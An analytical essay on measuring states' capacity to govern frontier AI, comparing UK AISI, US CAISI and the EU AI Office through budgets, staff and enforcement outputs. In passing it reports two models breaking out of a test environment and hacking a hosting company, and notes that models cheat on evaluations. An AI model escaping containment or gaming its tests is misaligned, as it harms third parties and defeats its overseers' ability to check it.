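# Input and output indicators of a state's capacity to govern frontier AI

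## The ability to govern frontier AI and how it is measured

State capacity is a state's ability to achieve the aims of its policies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which currently come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A state's capacity to govern frontier AI is therefore its ability to find out what these models can do and to get the companies that develop them to comply with its policies. Analysts cannot observe this ability directly, so they judge it by indicators that they can observe. Input indicators measure what a public body has, such as money, staff and computing power, while output indicators measure what it has done, such as models tested, rules enforced and incidents investigated.

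In the European Union, for example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Article 101*, published by the European Commission, caps the fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. In the week before the power took effect, press reports put the number of people in the unit that evaluates the models at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 38 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, citing a Commission official).

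Thirty-odd people cannot examine every general-purpose model on the European market in depth. Fining a company also takes labour. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings, hear the reply, and build a file that will withstand review by the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the staff count does not show how many models need close examination. If only five or six do, thirty-odd people may be enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations pressing for early enforcement, argued to Soares that the office should concentrate its few people on the few companies with the most capable models. The count also does not show how skilled the staff are, and it excludes outside help. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf.

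### Four jobs and three public bodies

To govern frontier AI, a state has to learn what the models can do, make rules, get companies to obey them, and respond when something goes wrong.

A government has to learn early what a model can do, because otherwise it has little basis for deciding which rules it needs. The main tool for this is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations too. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and that only governments can test for national-security risks, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge.

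Rules range from statutes to technical standards and codes. The EU has a statute, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show that they comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta did not. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice for enforcement and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

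Governments faced a concrete case of the last of the four jobs in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such an incident, a government has to find out what happened and whether it could happen again, and then get the developer to change whatever allowed it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents.

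A state can do one of these jobs well and be almost unable to do another. The three public bodies discussed most often in connection with frontier AI differ in this way.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers about emerging risks and researches ways to reduce them. UK AISI has no regulatory powers and depends on developers for access to unreleased models. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 critique *Safety first?* called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

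The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is also the centre's new name, sets out its mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and to help industry write voluntary standards. The centre's agreements with developers are also voluntary, and the mandate gives it no power to compel or punish.

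The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and promotes the use of AI in Europe. Its legal powers are far stronger than those of the British and American bodies. The Commission can demand documents, test a model with access to its source code, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines.

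Because these bodies have such different mandates, comparing them on a single indicator can be very misleading. UK AISI would always score zero on fines imposed, however good its tests were. Counting models tested before release would favour the two bodies whose whole purpose is testing over an office that may get a company to change course without running a test.

An indicator that covers only a state's best-known AI body measures only part of that state's capacity, and probably a smaller part in the United States than elsewhere. UK AISI is one part of the British government's work on AI. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the government announced that the institute's new criminal misuse team would work jointly with the Home Office, and that its security work would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy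 and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Its own national-security evaluations are unclassified, so any classified ones would appear in another agency's figures. In the EU, national authorities enforce the AI Act for many of the systems that companies build on top of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that effective enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities adequate resources.

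### From inputs to outcomes

People who assess public programmes usually divide them into four stages. Inputs are the resources a public body has: budget, staff, and compute, which is the computing power available to train, run or test AI models. Activities are what the staff do with those resources from day to day. Outputs are finished pieces of work, such as a completed evaluation or a decision against a company. Outcomes are the changes that officials wanted the work to cause, such as safer conduct by developers. An input indicator therefore measures resources, and an output indicator measures finished work.

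Following one evaluation from start to finish makes the distinctions clearer. Suppose UK AISI wants to know how much a new model would help someone carry out a cyber attack, which is among the research questions it lists. The resources in this hypothetical example are real.

The institute's inputs are funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public supercomputers. A developer gives it an early version of a model. The activity is the evaluation itself, which takes a few weeks. Staff write tasks that resemble the steps of a real attack, run the model on each task many times, try to get around its refusals, and read through what it did. At the end they deliver a report to the developer and a briefing to ministers. The report is the output, and only then can an outsider count the evaluation as completed. If the developer then delays the release, or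 adds a filter that blocks requests for working attack code, that is an outcome. The outcome the public cares about comes later, when someone who would have used the model to break into a hospital's network fails to do so.

Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. The institute may have the money but be unable to hire anyone who understands attacks on industrial control systems, or the developer may grant access only two days before launch. Analysts call this first step, from resources to useful work, conversion. It depends on skill, legal powers, access and management, none of which appears in a budget. The tests may run but give wrong results, since models sometimes cheat on evaluations. CAISI has published research on this problem. A sound report may also change nothing. UK AISI says that it supports companies' safety decisions, but the companies still make them. The EU AI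 Office has more leverage, because the Commission can formally demand that a company act on a finding of serious risk.

The final step is the hardest to establish, because no one can observe an attack that did not happen and the developer may have been about to add the filter anyway. The early links in the chain are easy to count but are poor measures of safety. Almost nobody can count the late links, which are the results governments exist to achieve, and outputs fall in between. Christoph had this gap between what is countable and what matters in mind when he warned that the EU's framework might produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but contains no safety information anyone can act on. Such paperwork would still raise the output count.

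The same output can also lead to quite different outcomes depending on the model. In 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two open-weight models, which anyone can download. An evaluator can test such a model without the developer's agreement. But once the files are public, it is too late to delay the release, and safeguards the developer adds later do not reach copies already in circulation. An assessment might still change what federal agencies buy, because NIST reports an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations for government AI purchases. In a count of evaluations, each of these would carry the same weight as a test that stopped a dangerous launch.

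Some items are hard to place on the chain. If an item could be true of a body that has never tested a model or opened a case, it is not an output of that body, however much effort went into it.

A law is an output of the parliament that passes it, but an input for the agency that enforces it, because the agency needs it to turn its resources into enforcement. The EU's AI Act illustrates this because its parts came into force at different times. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anybody under them for another year. An analyst who treated the law as evidence of enforcement in autumn 2025 would have credited the EU with something that no official could yet do.

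An access agreement is similar. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. Such agreements don't show that any tests took place, although officials had to negotiate them and an annual report could fairly list them as achievements. The AI Security Institute lists its early access to models as a resource, alongside its funding and compute, which seems the right way to classify it.

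A filled vacancy counts only as an input, however hard recruiters worked to fill it, and an advertised one is still a plan. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in two units of the AI Office during 2027, which become inputs only when people start work in them. A request for information, a regulator's formal demand that a company supply documents or answers, is a small output. The AI Office sent its first on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A request becomes part of an outcome only if a company changes what it does.

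### Why capacity has to become something observable

A rough sense of whether a government can do its job is enough for much of everyday politics, but two groups of people need more precision because their methods do not work without it.

The first group writes scenarios, which are descriptions of several different futures that an organisation might face. A common method starts with two uncertain factors, called scenario axes, each of which could turn out high or low. If the axes are the speed of AI progress and state capacity, combining them gives four futures, such as one with fast progress and weak states. A planner can describe these futures without measuring state capacity. But to say where France or the United States stands today, or to notice that the world is moving from one future towards another, the planner needs an indicator that defines "high capacity" in a way two readers could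 check and agree on.

Forecasters face a stricter version of the same demand. A forecasting question is a question about the future that people assign probabilities to and someone later settles as yes or no. Its resolution criteria are the rules for deciding the answer from checkable evidence. "Will the EU be able to govern frontier AI by the end of 2027?" is worth asking but useless for forecasting, since reasonable people would still disagree about the answer in 2028. "Will the AI Office's safety unit have at least 60 staff on 31 December 2027?" can be settled. So can "Will the Commission announce by that date that it has completed an evaluation under Article 92?", provided that the Commission discloses such evaluations.

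Even the answer to the staffing question can depend on which count its rules name. The counts of 36 and 38 appeared two days apart, so a question with a threshold of 37 could have resolved either way. A question writer can fix this by naming one source in advance. It is much harder to define in advance what would count as a competent evaluation, or as a company changing its conduct because of government pressure. A question writer who turns capacity into something that can be settled ends up asking about facts that can be looked up rather than the state's abilities.

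How much that substitution matters depends on how closely the available indicator tracks the real ability. The first question is therefore whether input or output indicators better predict how well a state will govern frontier AI. Answering it requires an independent measure of that ability, and AI governance has hardly any track record on which to base one. The EU AI Office, for example, was only about two years old when it received its enforcement powers. Much of the relevant evidence comes instead from older regulators and from public health, and applying it to AI requires a separate argument. The second question is why scenario writers and forecasters so often choose input indicators when they could use output indicators or both.

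## Capacity as what a state can do and as what it does

Political scientists were debating whether to judge a state by what it has or by what it does long before governments had AI offices. Fukuyama (2013) renewed the debate in *What Is Governance?* by rejecting results as a measure of how good a government is. He and his critics wrote about whole countries and drew their examples from taxation, schools and policing, so applying their arguments to AI regulators requires inference.

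Two invented regulators illustrate the disagreement. Norland's AI office has 300 technical staff, its own supercomputer and the legal power to fine developers. It has opened no cases because its minister, who wants to attract AI companies, told it not to. Westria's office has 12 staff and almost no compute. Last year it issued 400 orders, nearly all for trivial faults such as late or unsigned forms. Norland ranks higher by number of staff and Westria by number of orders, but neither count measures whether an office could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

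### Four ways to judge a government

Fukuyama defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He separates how well officials carry out a policy from whether the policy is good, so an authoritarian state can be well governed. He considers four things an analyst could measure: the procedures officials follow, their capacity, their outputs and the autonomy their political superiors allow them.

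The procedural approach goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who listed ten features of a modern bureaucracy, among them a clear hierarchy, fixed salaries and recruitment on technical qualifications. Fukuyama would still ask whether a body hires on merit and how much expertise it requires. But he points out that a merit-based bureaucracy can be very bad at getting things done, and Weber's list leaves out the power to enforce anything.

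Fukuyama uses "capacity" to mean a state's resources and the professional quality of its staff. The most common measure is how much tax a state collects, because collecting tax takes ability and funds the state's other work. His example of professional quality is the central banks of developing countries, which he thinks were far better run in the early twenty-first century than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because their staff had become more professional.

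Autonomy is the freedom that politicians leave to officials. Detailed rules on everything prevent officials from using their judgement, but officials who answer to nobody may pursue their own goals, so the best amount of autonomy lies in between. That amount is higher for a body full of trained professionals than for one full of incompetent political appointees. Contradictory instructions also reduce autonomy. Fukuyama argues that the American passenger railway Amtrak could become profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve rural places with few passengers.

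Fukuyama recommends rating public bodies on capacity and autonomy and leaving outputs out. Norland's office is a good argument for including autonomy, since its minister's instruction explains its empty record and no measure of resources would reveal that instruction. Such instructions are hard to detect. An analyst could count political appointees, but Fukuyama concedes that politicians can hamstring a body in ways unrelated to staffing, as Norland's minister has done. The definition also has an odd consequence. If governing well means carrying out the wishes of one's political superiors, an office that does nothing because its minister wants nothing done fully meets the standard.

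### The case against results, and against resources

Fukuyama's most important objection to measuring capacity by outputs is that they depend partly on society. The Coleman Report, a 1960s study of American schools, found that pupils' results depended much more on factors such as family and friends than on what the public sector put into education. The political scientist Joel Migdal similarly argued that two states equally able to regulate could get different results if one faced a society better organised to resist.

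Fukuyama adds that public services are hard to measure. Test scores are a poor measure of education and encourage teachers to teach to the test, and the number of cases a court clears does not measure the quality of its justice. Results are also hard to separate from norms. A police state may reduce street crime by arresting and torturing suspects on a large scale, but most liberal democrats would accept more crime to avoid that. He concludes that results are better treated as an outcome to be explained by the quality of the state than as a measure of that quality.

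Much of what Fukuyama calls output, such as literacy and health, is what programme evaluators call outcome. His objections therefore apply unequally to the output indicators that analysts might use for AI. His objection that society also shapes results matters much less for a count of orders, because Westria's officials alone decide how many to issue. It matters somewhat more for evaluations, since UK AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. His objection about measurement applies in full, and Westria's 400 orders closely resemble the cleared court cases. His objection about norms also applies, because a regulator could finish investigations faster by refusing to hear the companies' side.

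The first objection also contains a disagreement about what capacity is. If capacity is a property of the state alone, like the size of an army, resistance from companies distorts the measurement and an analyst should try to remove its effect. If it is the ability to get particular companies to comply, their resistance is part of what the analyst wants to measure. The second view fits frontier AI better, because a regulator that could control ten small developers but not the one large developer in its country lacks the ability that matters. On this view, the remaining distortion is good conduct that would have happened anyway.

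Fukuyama is nearly as doubtful about measuring capacity by resources. The level of tax reflects what politicians choose to collect as well as what they could collect. The United States showed in the two World Wars that it could tax far more heavily than it does in peacetime. Governments can also waste what they collect, and a state that lives on oil revenue or foreign aid has money but hasn't shown that it can raise it through taxes. He also cites Judith Tendler's study of a poor, under-resourced state in north-eastern Brazil that still achieved very good results, and attributes such differences in performance partly to organisational culture.

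National averages can hide differences between agencies. Fukuyama describes research that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies, because Brazil has "islands of excellence" that a single national figure would not show. An AI office could likewise be much more or less capable than the rest of the state, so a high national score is weak evidence of the office's capacity.

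### Performance as what counts

Rotberg (2014), in *Good Governance Means Performance and Results*, responded to the rejection of outputs by arguing that governance should mean the services a government delivers. If leaders want to improve people's lives, he argued, analysts should estimate what governments deliver instead of relying on impressions of their quality or their officials' autonomy. Boardman (2014), in *Assessing Governance*, also disagreed with rejecting outputs, and urged scholars of public administration to study policy outcomes in what he called "national mission areas".

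Rotberg judges a state by the services it delivers, and by that standard the offices in Norland and Westria would get about the same low mark. The appeal of the standard is clear in Norland. If criminals use a new model to break into a hospital's network there, the patients gain nothing from the 300 staff who had orders to leave the developer alone. Westria's 400 orders about signatures also deliver almost no services. But a new minister could put Norland's office to work within weeks and could do very little with Westria's, and anyone who wants to predict what happens next needs to know about this difference.

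Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) reports two common complaints from other critics of Fukuyama: that he ignores governance by private bodies, and that he doesn't say what good governance should look like. The first complaint matters for AI because developers test their own models. A country's AI might be safe because its companies are careful, even though the state could do nothing if they stopped being careful. A state judged by performance would then get credit for the companies' work.

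The World Bank's public sector unit sided with Fukuyama for a different reason, which Nick Manning and Jordan Holt set out in *How can we measure state capacity?*. They divide the public sector into upstream bodies at the centre of government, such as those that manage budgets and civil service hiring, and downstream bodies that deliver services or regulate. They argue that judging the quality of a downstream output requires knowing how much it contributed to the policy's objective, which is notoriously hard to establish. They would therefore measure the central bodies, looking for example at whether public debt stays within agreed limits or how the government manages its staff. Holt and Manning (2014) made the same case in a journal article, *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*.

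Looking at central government bodies helps less than has been suggested, because an economic boom that no official caused can keep public debt within its limits. Still, these bodies matter to an AI regulator because they write the pay and hiring rules it depends on when competing with OpenAI for engineers.

The four criteria that the World Bank unit set for an indicator are useful wherever one measures:

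- The indicator should be *behavioural*: it should capture how an institution works in practice rather than its legal form. Manning and Holt mention laws that cap government deficits, which have at best a marginal effect on what governments actually do.
- It should be *action-worthy*, meaning that a change in the behaviour it captures makes a difference to results.
- It should be *actionable*, or specific enough to point to a step that would change the score.
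- It should be *replicable*, so that different assessors reach the same result.

These criteria do not favour inputs over outputs, even though their inventors sided with Fukuyama. Norland's staff count is replicable if somebody fixes who counts as staff, and it is actionable in the shallow sense that the government could hire more people. It is not behavioural, because a payroll does not show what staff do. Westria's order count is behavioural and replicable, but it is not action-worthy, since doubling the number of orders about signatures would make nobody safer. The share of serious findings on which a developer acted within a month might pass all four tests. To compute it, an assessor would need both the regulator's findings and the developer's response, and few outsiders could get either.

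### Capacity as a causal link

In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2017) tried to define state capacity before asking how to measure it. They defined it as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. A high-capacity government is therefore more likely to achieve an intended outcome than a low-capacity government that adopts the same policy for the same purpose. The definition draws on Robert Dahl's account of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For frontier AI, A is the state and B is a developer.

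The comparison with what B would otherwise have done separates capacity from outcomes. Lindvall and Teorell do not write it as a formula, but for a single policy it comes to this:

effect = Pr(*y* with *p*) − Pr(*y* without *p*)

Suppose a government requires developers to report serious incidents, and nine out of ten comply. If eight of them would have reported anyway, the effect of the rule is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. In another country only six out of ten report, but only one would have done so without the rule, so the effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The second government has shown more power over its developers, even though the first country has the better outcome. The first government may have been just as powerful, since it had little left to change. An analyst who looked only at reporting rates would rank the rules' effects in the wrong order. The effects are also hard to measure, because nobody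 can observe the same country with and without the rule at the same time.

Westria is a difficult case for this definition because Lindvall and Teorell count only intended outcomes. They see little use in crediting a state with an ability to do things it does not want to do. If Westria's government wants only tidy paperwork, and its orders produce it, Westria counts as highly capable. Lindvall and Teorell accept that this restriction makes it hard to compare states with very different aims, such as North Korea and Sweden. To compare regulators, an analyst has to fix the same *y* for all of them, for instance that no developer releases a model that has failed an agreed safety test. With that *y*, Westria's orders have almost no effect on the outcome. The effect of Norland's orders remains unknown, because its government has not adopted the policy that the analyst would need to observe.

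Since nobody can observe a causal effect directly, Lindvall and Teorell propose measuring the resources, *r*, that strengthen it. They name revenue, human capital (a trained and reliable workforce) and information. They include information because a state can punish only if it can tell who complies and who does not. This applies well to AI, because a regulator that cannot test a model cannot tell whether a developer has removed a dangerous capability or only claims to have, which makes its power to fine much less effective. They also argue that modern high-capacity states have so many resources that they seldom need to use coercion, so a state that imposes few penalties may be a strong one whose threats deter violations.

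### The circularity argument

Another reason Lindvall and Teorell prefer resources is that measures inferred from observed outcomes cannot then explain those outcomes. For example, an analyst might conclude that a country has a capable AI regulator because its developers behave safely, then credit the regulator for the safe behaviour. This is circular, because the analyst inferred the regulator's capability from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

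In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga, Lindvall and Teorell (2020) criticise the field for inferring state capacity from outcomes such as vaccination rates, violent crime and tax evasion. Few available measures avoid such data entirely. They argue that it is better to concentrate on the "inputs" of state capacity. Their own measure concerns information and covers 85 states from 1789 onwards. It combines five indicators: a regular and reliable census, statistical yearbooks, a civil register, a population register, and a government agency that processes statistics.

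The argument is sound, but it applies only when an analyst measures capacity by an outcome and then uses that capacity to explain the same outcome. Measuring capacity by vaccination rates and using it to explain tax evasion is not circular, though a third factor such as national wealth may drive both.

The preferred inputs also include much finished work. A census is work that a public body has completed, but Brambor and colleagues can call it an input because other parts of the state then use it to levy taxes or plan schools. Fukuyama's usual capacity measure, tax collected, is likewise an achievement of the tax authority and a resource for everyone else. By the same logic, an evaluation of a frontier model is an output of the office that runs it and an input to any decision about restricting the model. The objection in this literature is to measuring capacity by the effects that capacity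 is supposed to explain, which does not justify preferring budgets and headcounts over every record of work done.

Brambor and colleagues set two tests for a key resource: a government can transfer it from one policy area to another, and its use does not depend on what a particular leader wants. Information about the population passes both tests, since almost any government has a use for it. An AI office's resources do less well on both. Engineers who can test a model for cyber attack skills might move to another security agency, but they could not do much for a pensions office. Whether anyone uses them also depends heavily on who is in power, as Norland's minister shows. A government that cares about AI risk will tend to fund its AI office generously, so a large budget is partly a sign of what the government wants. This weakens the claim that inputs measure ability alone.

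Lindvall and Teorell acknowledge in a footnote that having resources is not the same as using them effectively. Even if Norland's minister withdrew the instruction, the state might fail to turn its inputs into useful work, because staff who have never brought a case may not know how to bring one.

### Unwilling or unable

A regulator that has taken no enforcement action may have decided not to act or may have been unable to. Hanson and Sigman (2021) warn in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* that assessing capacity by a state's effects on society risks confusing the two. A country whose AI office chose not to act would have the same enforcement record as a country with no AI office.

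Their own method is to treat capacity as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly but that leaves traces in many imperfect indicators. They take 21 indicators for the years 1960 to 2015, including tax revenue, census frequency, military spending and expert ratings of the civil service. In its simplest form the model is

*x* = *c* + *λy* + *ε*

Here *x* is a country's value on one indicator in one year, and *y* is its unobserved capacity in that year (Lindvall and Teorell use the letter differently). The constant *c* sets the indicator's baseline, *λ* is how strongly the indicator responds to capacity, and *ε* is everything else that affects it. The computer estimates all the unknowns together. Indicators that move closely with the others influence the estimate more than noisy ones do. Each country gets a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

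Hanson and Sigman distinguish three kinds of state capacity: raising revenue, using force and administering policy. They expected the three to support one another, and tested whether they could separate them in their data. Only the one-dimensional version of their model gave consistent results, which they interpreted as a sign that the three are closely connected in practice. This finding concerns the broad capacity of states over half a century, so it does not show that a state able to collect taxes can also evaluate an AI model.

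Expert ratings of bureaucratic quality correlated with the capacity estimate at 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Military spending per head correlated at 0.70, but military personnel per thousand people only at 0.26, and police officers per thousand people at 0.03, which is practically no relationship. Hanson and Sigman suggest that weak rulers may hire more security staff because they are weak, that skill and organisation may matter more than numbers, or that the estimate may miss some of the coercive capacity that lies in security personnel. Police headcount does not move with the other indicators, several of which are experts' opinions. This is a reason to be cautious about judging an AI office by its headcount, although a police force is only distantly comparable to a team of engineers.

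The latent-variable method also does not separate will from ability if most of the indicators mix the two. Hanson and Sigman note that in states that are good at collecting tax, the level of revenue reflects a policy choice, so they also look at the share that comes from income taxes, which are harder to administer than duties on trade. An equivalent indicator for AI would be whether an office completed any technically difficult evaluations, rather than how many evaluations it completed.

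Scenario writers have to decide whether their "state capacity" axis means ability alone or ability together with will. A description of what governments will probably do next year should combine the two, because Norland's unused staff will protect nobody while the instruction stands. But scenarios about frontier AI usually contain a shock, such as a serious accident, and a shock changes will much faster than ability. For example, the American government had been able to collect far more tax all along, and war made it want to. Lindvall and Teorell add that a state cannot build high-quality administration quickly. After an accident, Norland could be enforcing its rules within weeks, while Westria would still have 12 staff, however alarmed its government was.

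A single axis that mixes ability with will puts both countries at the low end and hides this difference. It is better to use the axis for ability alone and treat will as something that events in the story can change. That choice favours input indicators, although long inaction also reduces ability, since staff who are never allowed to bring a case may leave.

An assessment of capacity also depends on whether it measures an agency or the whole state. UK AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything, which is plainly an inability of the institute. The lack of such powers looks more like a choice by the British state, because Parliament could grant them. An analyst measuring the institute should count the missing powers against its capacity, while one measuring the state should ask how quickly Parliament could legislate.

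### Forecasting with past results

The circularity argument concerns explanation and is much weaker when the aim is to forecast. A bank can use people's repayment of earlier loans to predict whether they will repay new ones, even if it doesn't know why some people repay. Similarly, a forecaster can use the number of orders Westria issued last year to predict how many it will issue this year. The predictor only has to be available before the result is known.

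Hanson and Sigman offer something close to such a test. They compared each country's estimated capacity in 1960, or the earliest year available, with conditions in 2010. After allowing for differences in initial income, democracy and taxation, an extra point of capacity (roughly one standard deviation on their scale) was associated with about 12 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 and about five more years of life expectancy. Nobody could have made quite this forecast in 1960, because the model used data from the whole period to estimate how informative each indicator is. The result also doesn't show that capacity caused the improvement, though a reliable association can be enough for forecasting.

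Past results are a good guide for a forecaster only while the conditions that produced them last. Norland's record of no cases is a very good basis for predicting another year of no cases, but only until the minister changes. Forecasting beyond that change requires knowing why there were no cases. This matters more for frontier AI than for infant mortality, because laws, models and governments' attitudes have all been changing within single years. For example, the European Commission's record from the year before it could fine anyone is a poor guide to the years after.

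The other difficulty is that forecasters can choose predictions that are too easy to get right. If someone correctly predicts next year's order count from this year's, they learn that Westria's office keeps up its habits, but not whether it could handle a serious case. The reasoning is then circular again, this time because of what the forecaster chose to predict.

### The missing yardstick

Testing whether one indicator predicts a state's real ability better than another requires an independent measure of that ability. Political scientists who study state capacity have never agreed on one. Andrews (2014) argues that discussions of governance should start from a clear conceptual framework but often do not, and agrees with Fukuyama that the field still lacks a good answer to what governance is.

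Even critics of measuring capacity by results use results to judge it. Fukuyama knows that the poor Brazilian state was capable because it achieved good outcomes. He also argues from performance when he rejects China's 2010 rating in the Worldwide Governance Indicators, a widely used set of country ratings. He finds China's place at the 60th percentile for government effectiveness meaningless because, in his admittedly subjective judgement, China had managed its economy "nothing short of" miraculously for three decades. Lindvall and Teorell recommend measuring the resources "known to increase state capacity", but researchers could learn this only by seeing, in some cases, that states with more of those resources achieved more of what they intended.

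Checking a new measure against existing ones does not solve the problem if they all draw on the same evidence. Hanson and Sigman's capacity estimate correlates at 0.91 with the government effectiveness score from the Worldwide Governance Indicators. They explain that those indicators overlap with the ones they used, so part of the agreement comes from counting the same evidence twice.

A much better check in the same article uses undeliverable letters. Alberto Chong and colleagues had sent ten to each of 159 countries to see how many would come back. About 60 per cent did, after an average of about 228 days. Allowing for income, countries that scored one point higher on the capacity estimate returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters, and returned them about 69 days sooner. Every postal service faced the same task, so a country could not score better by having less to do. The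 check is limited because returning letters is a small part of what a state does.

Frontier AI has no accepted measure of this kind, and every candidate has faults. One candidate is developers' conduct, which governments want to change, but companies may behave well for their own reasons. Expert ratings are quick to collect, but experts who know little else about an office may simply rate its budget. A common test would be closer to the ten letters. Someone could give every government's evaluators the same model with a dangerous behaviour hidden in it, and record who found it and how long they took. This would measure the ability to evaluate but not the ability to enforce.

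The choice of criterion can determine which indicator predicts best and which state ranks higher. If the criterion is the number of orders issued next year, last year's orders will predict it best and Westria will rank higher. If it is finding the hidden behaviour, staff and compute will probably predict better, which favours Norland. If it is whether a large developer delays a launch at the regulator's request, there is no obvious reason to expect either count to be much use.

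## Budgets, staff and compute as indicators

Published figures for AI offices' budgets and staff can be years out of date, and some describe money or posts that do not exist yet. Before comparing them, an analyst has to find out what each figure covers.

### Budgets

"Budget" can mean the sum a government proposes, the sum its legislature approves, or the sum an agency commits to wages and contracts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that approved and committed sums can differ widely. Congress approved $51 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2025, but NIST committed only $38 million of it. For 2026, Congress approved $56 million and NIST expected to commit $70 million. Approved money grew by 10 per cent between the two years, while committed money was expected to grow by 83 per cent.

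CAISI gets a small share of this. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress to prioritise NIST, puts the centre's share for 2026 at $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the two previous years. The $10 million was a ceiling, because Congress's instruction, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, was for "up to" that amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's total at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from a federal technology fund.

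Proposed budgets for the centre are much higher. NIST asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, though Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), presented in June, put the request at $28 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would need closer to $100 million. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress met in January that would provide $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The centre cannot spend any of this proposed money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from earlier in November, still put its budget at $10 million a year.

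UK AISI's figure of £66 million per financial year is much clearer, but it may soon be out of date. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October 2026, but did not give the period. The new money would nearly triple the budget if it were spent in one year, but would add £40 million a year if it were spread over three. Until the government publishes the period, £66 million remains the only usable annual figure. The institute also lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, and does not specify whether this comes out of the £66 million.

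The most quoted figure for the EU AI Office is €46.5 million, an estimate by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares it with UK AISI's initial £100 million. The article doesn't present either as an annual sum, so the €46.5 million should not be compared with the British £66 million a year. The office's budget also pays for promoting AI in Europe, which UK AISI does not do.

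Even the ratio between two budgets depends on these choices. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Most of the difference comes from the loan. At the exchange rate in Transformer's earlier article, £66 million is about $89 million, which is nearly nine times $10 million and nearly six times $15 million.

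A budget line also omits what the parent organisation provides. NIST's request would more than double CAISI's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million. CyberScoop reported that NIST had already lost more than 700 positions since January 2025 and that its Information Technology Laboratory had lost about 89 people, leaving 289. If CAISI relies on colleagues in those laboratories, it could have less help available even with a larger budget of its own.

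### Staff

Staff figures can count people, positions (including vacant ones) or labour. NIST reports 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026 but only 82 full-time equivalents, a unit of labour in which two half-time employees count as one. For the 34 new positions it wants at CAISI, NIST assumes that hiring delays will reduce the first year's labour by a quarter, to 25 full-time equivalents.

NIST's budget tables do not separate CAISI's existing staff from the rest of its AI workforce. Transformer says that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If that refers to total staff, and UK AISI still has the roughly 250 people it reported in August 2025, CAISI has at most about 83. This upper limit is hardly informative, since all of NIST's AI work occupies 82 full-time equivalents.

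About 90 of those 250 people at UK AISI were technical staff, and by mid-2026 the institute claimed more than 100. But another official AISI page, which listed news from February 2026, still gave "over 30 technical staff", which matches a May 2024 progress report. Anyone who relied on that page would have underestimated the technical team by about two-thirds.

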